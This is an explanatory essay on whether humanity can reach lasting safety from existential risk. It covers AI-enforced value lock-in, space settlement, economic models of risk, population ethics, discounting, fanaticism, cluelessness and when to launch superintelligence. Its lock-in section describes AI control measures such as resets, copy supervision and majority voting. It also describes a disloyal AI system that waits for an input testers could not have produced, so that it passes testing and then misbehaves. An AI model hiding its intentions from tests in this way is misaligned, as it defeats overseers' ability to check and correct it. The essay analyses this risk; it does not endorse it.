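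1. **Store the values.** A written constitution covers few of the cases that its authors never imagined. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think about a new technology. But an institution could store an AI system that understands its aims in detail, or a computer emulation of a founder's brain, and consult it about each new problem.
2. **Keep the copies exact.** Computers can hold the same data in many places and go by the majority whenever two copies differ. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five, it is wrong about once in 10¹⁷.
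3. **Replace the staff.** Soldiers and officials have aims of their own, and regimes fall when they stop obeying. AI systems aligned with the institution could do all the work that keeps it going.
4. **Check for drift.** AI systems have to learn about the world, and learning might change their goals. The institution could reset them often and have less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies from the archive, give each one the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree.
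5. **Prevent a revolt.** The institution would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle space beyond its reach.

To estimate how expensive the last step could be, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting at least as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour. That comes to $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for the whole world, about seven times the world's economic output. But they cite past declines in computing prices of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, in twenty years the cost would drop to around $2,400 per person per year. They also think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

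The same methods could enforce agreements between rivals. Treaties often fail because governments can sign them and later break them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that two powers could jointly build AI systems whose only aim is to carry out the agreement, and give those systems the military means to do so. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future leaders. A permanent ban on some weapon could begin this way without anyone conquering the world.

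They don't think history is strong evidence against their view. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because other countries defeated it, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Regimes have also changed course when their leaders died, and AI systems don't age. Not aging may be a small advantage, though. They report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if nobody aged.

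### What could still go wrong

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing values and defeating rivals than about keeping AI systems loyal. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They name three outside events that could end even a dominant institution: meeting a more powerful alien civilisation, running out of usable energy, and a physical upheaval of the whole universe. They are unsure whether a very centralised world would be more vulnerable to hacking.

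Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These are claims about what is possible, and they don't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build such an institution. The idea of lock-in used to have even less support. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists it among the weakest parts of the blog's own series, which relies on it, and mentions only informal notes by Riedel in support.

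Alignment might be easier for such an institution than for today's AI companies. It would need only human-level systems, and because it had no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods to check them. But it would have to fail less than once in ten million centuries, and nobody can learn from experience that an institution is that reliable. Simulated tests help, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that testers can't generate every input a system might meet. A disloyal system could wait for an input that the testers couldn't have produced, such as the factors of a very large number. Majority voting works only when errors are independent, so it doesn't help if every copy has the same flaw.

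Stability can also threaten survival. An institution that feared drift might ban philosophy and then scientific research. If it did so before it could leave Earth, it would die with the planet's last complex life in one or two billion years. That would meet the target at the start of this section but rule out a future among the stars. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a problem that could arise sooner. If an AI system's values became fixed before anyone realised that economic growth was raising existential risk, the system might never act to reduce it.

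A permanent authority could also be an existential catastrophe in its own right. The five steps would work about as well for a tyrant as for a democracy, and Finnveden and colleagues note that some authoritarian leaders have wanted this kind of lasting control. If one of them succeeded, humanity might be extremely safe from extinction and still have lost most of its potential. (*Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more* discusses whether locked-in values would be good ones.)

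Finnveden and colleagues propose a compromise, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Later generations could then correct mistakes, but they could also vote to dismantle the protections, so giving people more freedom to change the system weakens the guarantee that it will keep them safe. To meet a target risk of one in ten million per century, the chance that they ever vote to dismantle the protections has to be tiny.

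### Spreading out

Some people expect safety to come from distance instead. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation has to settle space, and Elon Musk has given a similar reason for wanting a colony on Mars. If disasters struck independently, ten settlements that each had a 1% chance of destruction in a given century would have a one in 10²⁰ chance of all being destroyed in that century.

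Thorstad accepts this reasoning for asteroids and supervolcanoes but not for the dangers that worry people most. In *High risk, low reward*, he questions whether a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth. Distances between stars might give people years of warning, but he thinks humanity won't spread that widely for many millennia, so this wouldn't end the time of perils soon.

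Superintelligence weakens Thorstad's point about timing, because it could make interstellar travel possible much sooner. It doesn't weaken his point about machines, since a hostile superintelligence could travel as fast as the settlers. New settlements might also fight one another, and some writers he cites argue that expansion into space would increase existential risk for that reason. Finnveden and colleagues describe a stage at which independent groups have left in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again.

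Spreading out for safety therefore conflicts with relying on a single authority for it. Independent settlements can survive each other's mistakes, but nobody can stop them from going to war. Settlers who all shared the same fixed values and agreed in advance on how to resolve disputes would have less to fight about, but any flaw in those values would spread to every star they settled.

### Growing wiser

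Two other arguments for lasting safety do not depend on superintelligence. Sagan argued that humanity is in danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, and will be safer once its wisdom catches up. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people stayed much the same.

Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk, and he tests two of the virtues. Unity would lead governments to protect everyone, not just their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, that would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Patience would require governments to make large sacrifices for people in the distant future. Some countries have appointed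 officials to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

His figure of 20 measures only how much more a united world would care. It leaves out unity's direct effects, such as ending arms races and the temptation to leave safety to other countries. Those effects could be much larger, but nobody has shown that they would come close to a factor of a million, or why we should expect unity soon.

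### Growing richer

Economists have suggested that pollution first rises as a country grows richer and then falls, because people who already have plenty will give up some income for cleaner air. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk follows a similar curve.

His model divides workers between making consumption goods, *C*, and safety goods, *H*. The risk at any time is

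*k* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant, *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *β* measures how strongly safety lowers it. If both exponents are 1, and a society doubles its consumption while quadrupling its safety goods, the risk halves.

As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. A society that allocates its workers well therefore moves more of them into safety work, and under the right conditions the risk falls towards zero. But in an early draft, Aschenbrenner warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research becomes much less productive.

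Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections to the 2020 version:

- Consumption is not the main danger. People fear AI and engineered diseases, which come from new technology.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks that the second risk is greater.
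- Societies don't allocate resources well. Each country bears only part of the cost of a global catastrophe, so each would rather leave the expense of preventing one to the others.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model meets the first objection by making technology a direct source of risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and let *x* be the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The risk is now

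*k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β*, which measures how strongly the share consumed affects the risk, is larger than *α*. Under this assumption, a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

Survival then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the risk falls so slowly that catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the risk falls fast enough for its total to stay finite, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. This holds even if the people in charge heavily discount the future.

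In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, *γ* is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the present risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 more years before falling, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%.

The risk falls very slowly. With the numbers in the simulation, the model's formula implies that the risk eventually shrinks by about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve and would take roughly 3,500 years to reach one in ten million per century. A richer society could still survive, but this time of perils is much longer than the single dangerous century that most arguments about superintelligence assume. The model also leaves out changes in natural risk, which growth might or might not reduce.

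Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It answers his point about consumption. But his point about dangerous safety research still gives reason to doubt that *β* is larger than *α*, the assumption that guarantees people can always buy more safety. His point about bad decisions also still applies, because the curve comes from a single planner who acts for the whole of society.

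Real governments compete, whereas the economic model is based on a unified planner. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries that fear conquest will build dangerous weapons, however rich they are. A singleton could act as the unified planner, so the economic argument may depend on something like the political change that people hope superintelligence will bring.

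### How likely lasting safety is

Thorstad also has a more general worry. People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be far more powerful, so we might expect risk to keep rising unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. A civilisation that had invented everything it could would face no more surprises from new technology, but it would have to survive the dangers of each invention to reach that point.

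He objected to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement but didn't address the argument from AI, because he thought it raised questions too difficult to settle in the same paper. He has since addressed one of those questions, how fast AI could improve itself, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If he is right to doubt that AI will improve rapidly, lasting safety might come much later than this century. But the kind of stability Finnveden and colleagues describe requires only roughly human-level AI, so slow progress would delay it without ruling it out.

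Bernard examines the AI argument directly. He breaks it down into 18 premises that it may need. Six are about the present danger, five about the value of the future and two about morality. The other five are about safety:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also protects people from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI system that simply obeys its makers.
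- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

Bernard calls the premises "potentially required" and grants that the argument might hold without some of them. He thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability, though he doesn't defend a particular figure. He says people who rely on it alone must be comfortable acting on chances below 1%.

He does offer an illustration. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.56% chance. At 50% each, the chance would be about one in 260,000. At 25% each, it would be about one in 69 billion. (The percentage he gives for that last case is 100 times too high.)

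These figures are probably too pessimistic, and Bernard warns against taking them seriously. The premises are not independent, because an AI system able to prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Several premises don't concern the survivors' safety. If only the five about safety mattered, a 75% chance for each would give 24% overall, and 90% for each would give 59%.

The gap between 24% and 59% hardly affects the value of reducing risk. A chance of one in 260,000 would matter more, because it is slightly below the level at which the safe future stopped outweighing everything else in the previous section's example.

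## Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count

Nearly all the value in the calculations so far comes from the lives of people who may never exist. Someone could accept every estimate of the risk and still deny that it would be a loss if those people never existed. Others think that benefits in the far future count for less, that it is foolish to chase tiny chances of enormous gains, or that nobody can foresee effects that far ahead.

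### The price of the total view

On the total view, 10¹⁶ happy lives are worth 10¹⁶ times as much as one. Adding up well-being in this way leads to what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, have a total of a trillion units. A population whose lives are barely worth living, at a hundredth of a unit each, has a higher total once it exceeds 100 trillion people, so on the total view it is the better world.

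Most people recoil from the repugnant conclusion, but it is hard to avoid. Parfit started with a population of excellent lives and added a separate group whose lives are less good but still well worth living. That harms nobody, so it doesn't seem to make things worse. He then evened out the two groups at a level slightly above their average, which looks like an improvement. The new population is larger than the original but has a lower quality of life, and repeating these steps leads to the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists jointly argued that a theory should not be ruled out just because it implies this conclusion.

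Some alternatives to the total view hardly affect the case for preventing extinction. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if it exceeds some minimum standard, but an advanced civilisation could presumably give its members lives far above it. The average view affects the case more. If 10¹⁶ future people lived twice as well as the 100 billion before them, the average over all of history would roughly double. Adding another 10⁴⁰ people at the same level would then leave the average almost unchanged. Survival would still be valuable, but its value would no longer grow with the size of the future.

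### Whether adding happy people is neutral

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, premise 5 is false and the argument can no longer count the astronomical numbers of future lives. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed (*How the argument is used to set priorities* discusses how far their lives alone support the conclusion).

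John Broome found this intuition attractive but argued against it in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding the child is exactly neutral in both cases, both outcomes are exactly as good as having no child, so they are equally good. But one of them is better, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off.

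Defenders can answer that adding the child is "neutral" because the worlds with and without it are perhaps not comparable, rather than equally good. Broome replied that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because when a neutral addition is combined with a loss to someone already alive, the combination may no longer count as worse than doing nothing. Similarly, a catastrophe that killed eight billion people and prevented trillions of neutral lives might not count as worse than avoiding it, which is much harder to believe than Narveson's remark.

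Person-affecting views also have trouble with choices about *who* will exist. Suppose a woman can either have a child now, whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child, whose life would be excellent. Most people think she should wait, although having the first child would harm nobody. "Wide" person-affecting views account for this judgment by comparing the two children as if they were the same person. Thornley objects that the choice can come in two steps. If she may have the first child, and may later decline to have the other, she can make two permissible choices and end up with the outcome she was not allowed to choose directly.

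Part of the argument still holds on a wide view. If a large population will exist anyway, it matters enormously whether those people live under a permanent tyranny, even if it wouldn't have mattered had they never existed. Someone who takes this view could therefore prioritize preventing a bad lock-in without regarding extinction as an astronomical loss.

Most people who are neutral about happy lives are not neutral about miserable ones. They think it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer, but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy child. This asymmetry can turn the argument upside down. Of 10¹⁶ future lives, suppose that 99.9% are happy and 0.1% are miserable. If the happy lives count for nothing, what remains is ten trillion miserable lives, and reducing the risk of extinction would do harm on balance. To avoid this, a defender of the asymmetry could let happy lives cancel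 out miserable ones without ever raising the total above zero. A mostly happy future would then be worth nothing, which removes the reason to end it but doesn't supply a reason to save it. (*Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more* considers futures that contain more bad than good.)

### Reasons that don't count heads

People who reject the total view may still care whether humanity survives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in what they are doing. Cancer research, for example, makes little sense if there will soon be no patients. Much of what makes our lives meaningful today depends on other people living after us.

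Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable in its own right. He denies that we have a reason to create people just because they would be happy. But we can value humanity the way someone might value a language, wanting it to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible. Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that early extinction would be a pity because it would leave important business unfinished, and Jonathan Knutzen developed the idea in *Unfinished Business* (2023).

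These are good reasons to avoid extinction, but none of them grows in proportion to the number of future lives. A cancer researcher needs successors for some decades, not a billion years. Once humanity completes a project, finishing it is no longer a reason to survive, and Frick's value doesn't double when the population does. These reasons therefore make extinction much worse than the deaths alone would, but not astronomically bad.

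That might still be enough to favour work on AI. In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, such work does more good than malaria nets if a catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing 25 billion lives. The deaths of everyone alive would account for eight billion, so humanity's survival would have to be worth another 17 billion. Someone moved by Scheffler or Frick could believe that, but only as a matter of judgement.

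### Whether later benefits count for less

A pure rate of time preference reduces the weight of a benefit merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/21,000, of the same benefit today. At the same rate, an endless future at today's level of well-being would count for only about as much as 100 undiscounted years at that level.

Economists also discount future money because people will probably be richer and gain less from an extra dollar. That is no reason to discount happiness itself. The chance of extinction does justify some discounting, but the models in *What a reduction in risk this century is worth* already include that chance.

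There are three main arguments for a pure rate. People's savings suggest they prefer earlier benefits, and some economists think public policy should respect that preference. Without a pure rate, the present generation might have to give up most of its income for its far more numerous successors. Finally, if parents may favor their own children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favor those who come soon after it over those who come much later.

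The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. At a rate of 1% a year, a ruler in 1026 should have prevented one death that year rather than 20,000 deaths in 2026. Partiality doesn't justify this, because a stranger born in 3026 is no closer to us than one born in 4026, yet the 1% rate gives the first 21,000 times the weight. The worry about sacrifice is better founded, but we can limit how much people have to give up without claiming that distant suffering hardly matters. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), the most common answer for the pure rate was zero, and the median was 0.5%.

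A 1% annual discount rate defeats the argument if humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size, but it may not if the population grows enormously. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, about 10¹⁵ times the present population. Discounting at 1% would take some 3,500 years to cancel an increase of that size. If superintelligence could bring it about within a few centuries, the increase would still far outweigh the discounting. Doubt about the rate also weakens the effect of discounting. If someone thinks 1% and zero are equally likely to be correct and averages the results, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps about half its value.

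### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that gives 100 years and has a 99.9% × 99.9% chance. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket slightly less likely to work. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

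Every exchange looked like an excellent deal, and each one increased the expected number of years. Yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have one of three unpleasant features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit, however large, there is a better gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of success.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for even a minute drop in the chance of winning it.
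- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts "fanaticism", which is nearly the same as recklessness. In his example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic kind of computer that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but he doesn't trust the feeling, citing an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

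His arguments don't assume that we should maximise expected value. One starts from the idea that multiplying all the stakes in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Someone who accepts this but rejects fanaticism must think that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, a trivial gain at the higher one is at least as good as any gain, however large, at the lower one.

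An old objection to the average view is that it makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem with risk. Beckstead and Thomas give a version in which value has an upper limit. If people in remote galaxies have already had wonderful lives, the universe may be close to that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty here would then add almost nothing.

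Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. It also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, is better than any finite benefit. Someone who follows expected value that far should perhaps abandon AI safety and look for the most likely route to an infinite reward. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is unpersuaded by the argument from distant galaxies and a related one of Wilkinson's, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism too. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests a middle position, in which a person may decline to rank the sure benefit against the long shot.

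The most direct way to escape fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But any outcome can look improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of each particular way those years could go, and ignoring all of them would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. They still think the result is an especially implausible form of timidity.

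Bradley Monton argues that we may ignore small probabilities because we live only once, so nobody can make enough bets for the winnings to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and that their gambles can succeed collectively. This works for a thousand donors who fund different medical trials, for example, because they are making a thousand separate bets. It works less well for existential risk, because donors who fund AI safety are all betting on the single outcome of whether humanity survives.

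### What one donor can change

Many estimates of existential risk from AI are between 1% and 10%, and nobody has to be a fanatic to worry about a 5% chance of disaster. The probabilities become tiny when we ask how much one person can reduce the risk. If a billion dollars reduces it by a thousandth of a percentage point, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, then a $100,000 donation reduces it by one in a billion, and a $100 donation by one in a trillion.

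If donors ignored chances of one in a billion, 10,000 people with $100,000 each would all keep their money, even though their combined billion dollars could have cut the risk by one in 100,000. Whether the work seemed worth doing would depend on how many people split the cost. We don't usually dismiss small probabilities this way when voting, though one ballot almost never decides the result. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for focusing on the far future can survive even if we discount small probabilities.

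Ignoring small probabilities weakens the argument more when those probabilities concern the future itself. In an earlier example, a one in 200,000 chance of lasting safety contributed as much value as everything else combined. Someone who ignores chances that small must treat the world as permanently dangerous, and cutting today's risk is then worth a fraction of a century. But someone who thinks lasting safety has a 20% chance can ignore one in 200,000 chances without changing their estimate. The objection therefore weakens the argument mainly for people who consider a safe and enormous future very unlikely.

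Uncertainty about ethics raises the same issue. A person who gives the total view only a 1% chance of being correct could multiply 10¹⁶ lives by 1% and still get 100 trillion. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that even slight confidence in total utilitarianism may be enough to settle the matter if we weigh moral theories by expected value. But philosophers disagree about whether we should weigh them that way. Beckstead and Thomas show that one common version of the method makes a person reckless if they give recklessness any chance of being right, so it cannot support the argument for anyone who already objects to fanaticism.

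### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Even small acts can have enormous consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which in turn delays everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

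These effects grow rather than fade, because each generation contains more people whose identity depends on the act. They also don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, their sum behaves like a random walk, so its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. The eventual difference between helping the old lady and not helping her will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to her, and we have no idea whether it will be good or bad.

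Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless. We have no more reason to expect that helping will lead to a future tyrant than that *not* helping will, so the two possibilities cancel in expected value, even though their actual effects won't. James Lenman objected that treating possibilities as equally likely whenever we can't tell them apart leads to contradictions. For example, if we know nothing about a book's colour, we could give red a one in two chance because the book is either red or not red, or a much smaller chance because red is one colour among many. Greaves answers that a restricted form of the principle is clearly reasonable in cases like the old lady's.

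Greaves's "complex" cases are more worrying, because we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of malaria aid, which may cause a lasting increase in the world's population. More people might mean more discoveries, but also more pollution and competition for resources. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

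In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) considers what follows if our evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of one precise number. Under the "maximality" rule, we may choose an option unless some other option is better on every probability in that range. He argues that this rule would not require us to prefer saving children from malaria to granting wishes to sick children, because the long-term effects could favour either and outweigh everything we can predict.

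The problem applies to AI safety too. A grant might help to align a dangerous system, or it might make AI more useful and speed up a race. Suppose the evidence allows any estimate from a one in a billion *increase* in extinction risk to a three in a billion reduction. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the grant's expected effect could be anything from 10 million lives lost to 30 million saved. If the future is larger, both figures grow in proportion, but we still don't know which is right.

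Cluelessness therefore threatens premise 4, that people can change the odds for the better. If every reasonable estimate shows that an effort would reduce risk, the argument still holds. If some show a reduction and others an increase, trying to reduce existential risk becomes one permissible choice among many. Cluelessness doesn't make malaria nets the better choice, because their long-term effects are just as unclear.

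### Tarsney's model of how effects fade

Tarsney sets aside the worry about whether an effect will be good or bad and asks how long it will last. In the comparison mentioned earlier, $1 million could either save about 333 people, giving them 10,000 years of healthy life in total, or slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years.

He cautiously assumes that humanity could raise that chance by only one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He mentions other estimates as high as 10⁻⁷.

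After those 1,000 years, two kinds of event can erase the difference that the money made. Civilisation may be destroyed anyway. Or, if humanity has died out, another civilisation may take its place, either from elsewhere in space or because a new intelligent species evolves on Earth. Let *r* now stand for the yearly rate of all such events. The probability that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), so the expected value of the spending is

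*p* × ∫ [value on Earth + value per star × *n*(*t*)] × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the change in the chance of survival and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that people have settled by year *t*. Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star. In his other model, nobody leaves the Solar System and the term for stars disappears.

The table gives the value of the spending on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

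| Yearly rate of erasing events | With space settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk is the better cause if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, the threshold of about 1.3% per century given earlier. Without settlement, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, and Tarsney notes that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so over part of the range, dividing *r* by ten multiplies the value by 10,000.

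The second threshold depends heavily on his tiny value for *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies a value of 10⁻⁸ for a million dollars, which is 500,000 times higher. If that whole gain lasted for the first 1,000 years, the threshold without space settlement would rise to 0.006 a year, or a risk of about 45% per century. The argument would then no longer require space settlement or a very safe future.

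Tarsney deals with the uncertainty by averaging over it. If space settlement has a one in 1,000 chance, and *r* has a one in 1,000 chance of being as low as one in a million, the money would be worth 47 times as much as the health programmes, even if it achieved nothing in every other case. Adding a one in a million chance that digital minds fill the space around each star raises the figure to 160 billion. One reviewer thought the probability of digital minds on that scale, or of very fast settlement, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits he can't prove it.

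This raises the problem of fanaticism again. Tarsney measures how much a choice depends on unlikely outcomes by removing the best and worst ones until the choice changes. On pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of working on existential risk could disappear once he removes outcomes with a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. On more optimistic assumptions, he would have to remove 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious but not fatal problem for people who maximise expected value, and that there is some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions. If *r* is one in 100,000, nearly all the value of the spending arrives within the next one or two million years.

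## Whether to build superintelligence sooner or later

If superintelligence could either destroy humanity or protect it, people have to decide how soon to build it. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but meanwhile people go on dying and other threats to humanity remain. How long people should wait depends mostly on whose lives count.

### The cost of delay on the total view

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that settling the Virgo Supercluster ten years late would lose 10³⁷ potential lives. He still thought that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. If people could use the galaxies for a billion years, a ten-year delay would waste a hundred-millionth of that future, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, equivalent to ten million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that a reduction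 of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The comparison depends on how long the future lasts, but not on how many people live in each century, because that number multiplies both sides. If humanity can expect only another five centuries, a percentage point is worth a delay of about five years. With a pure rate of time preference of 1% a year, it is worth about one year, however long the future is.

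Toby Ord later examined the value of faster progress in general in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He considered what would change if everything humanity will ever achieve happened a year earlier. If something beyond our control, such as the death of the stars, fixes the date when humanity ends, we gain an extra year at the level of the most advanced civilisation. But if humanity eventually destroys itself with its own technology, that happens a year earlier too, and the only difference to our history is the loss of a year at today's level. Ord concluded that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether faster progress is good or bad. Even in the favourable case, if humanity lasts a billion years, the extra year is worth only as much as reducing existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

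Some people reject this whole approach. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or war, and traces that idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper. Ordinary policy analysis gives most weight to people who are alive now or soon will be, and a ten-year delay would be a great loss for them.

### When to stop waiting

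Delay can also make humanity less safe, because another disaster might strike before superintelligence can prevent it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. But the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk from AI falls in the meantime, so a high risk alone doesn't justify delay. If the risk is 50% and no amount of research can reduce it, people who intend to launch eventually gain nothing by waiting.

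In 2021, Binder proposed a model of this choice that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls "minimalist". In the model, humanity is safe for good if the launch of superintelligence succeeds and dies out if it fails. The only goal is to make success as likely as possible. Each year of waiting exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction but improves the odds that the launch will go well. The best time to launch is therefore when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly background risk.

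In an example with invented numbers, the risk from AI is 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, while the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year.

- **Now:** A launch has a 90% chance of success. Waiting a year raises this to about 91%, a proportional gain of 1.1%. That is much more than the 0.1% risk of waiting, so people should wait.
- **After 23 years:** The risk from AI is about 1%. Another year would raise the chance of success by only 0.1%, which no longer exceeds the background risk, so people should launch.

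If we replace the background risk of extinction with ordinary mortality, the answer is to launch at once. Bostrom's 2026 paper puts ordinary mortality at 2.5% a year for the average person alive today, and a gain of 1.1% from waiting another year doesn't justify a 2.5% chance of dying. The technology and its dangers are the same in both calculations, so the 23-year difference comes entirely from whether we are trying to save humanity or the people alive today.

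If the risk from AI falls at a rate *k* and the yearly background risk is *b*, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk from AI falls to *b*/(*b* + *k*). A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would therefore launch at a risk of about 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Binder concludes that, because of this gap, if researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government may launch, and humanity may face more danger than if the researchers had kept the technique to themselves.

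The model also implies that people should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous AI is. If the background risk never falls, humanity is certain to die out without superintelligence, so even a poor chance of lasting safety is better than none. Someone who expects growing wealth or wisdom to reduce the background risk without superintelligence can reject that conclusion.

### Forty years or 1,400

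Bostrom said in 2003 that a person-affecting view favours speed, since people alive today will benefit from a great extension of life only if it comes before they die. In his 2026 paper he works out how much risk this could justify. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

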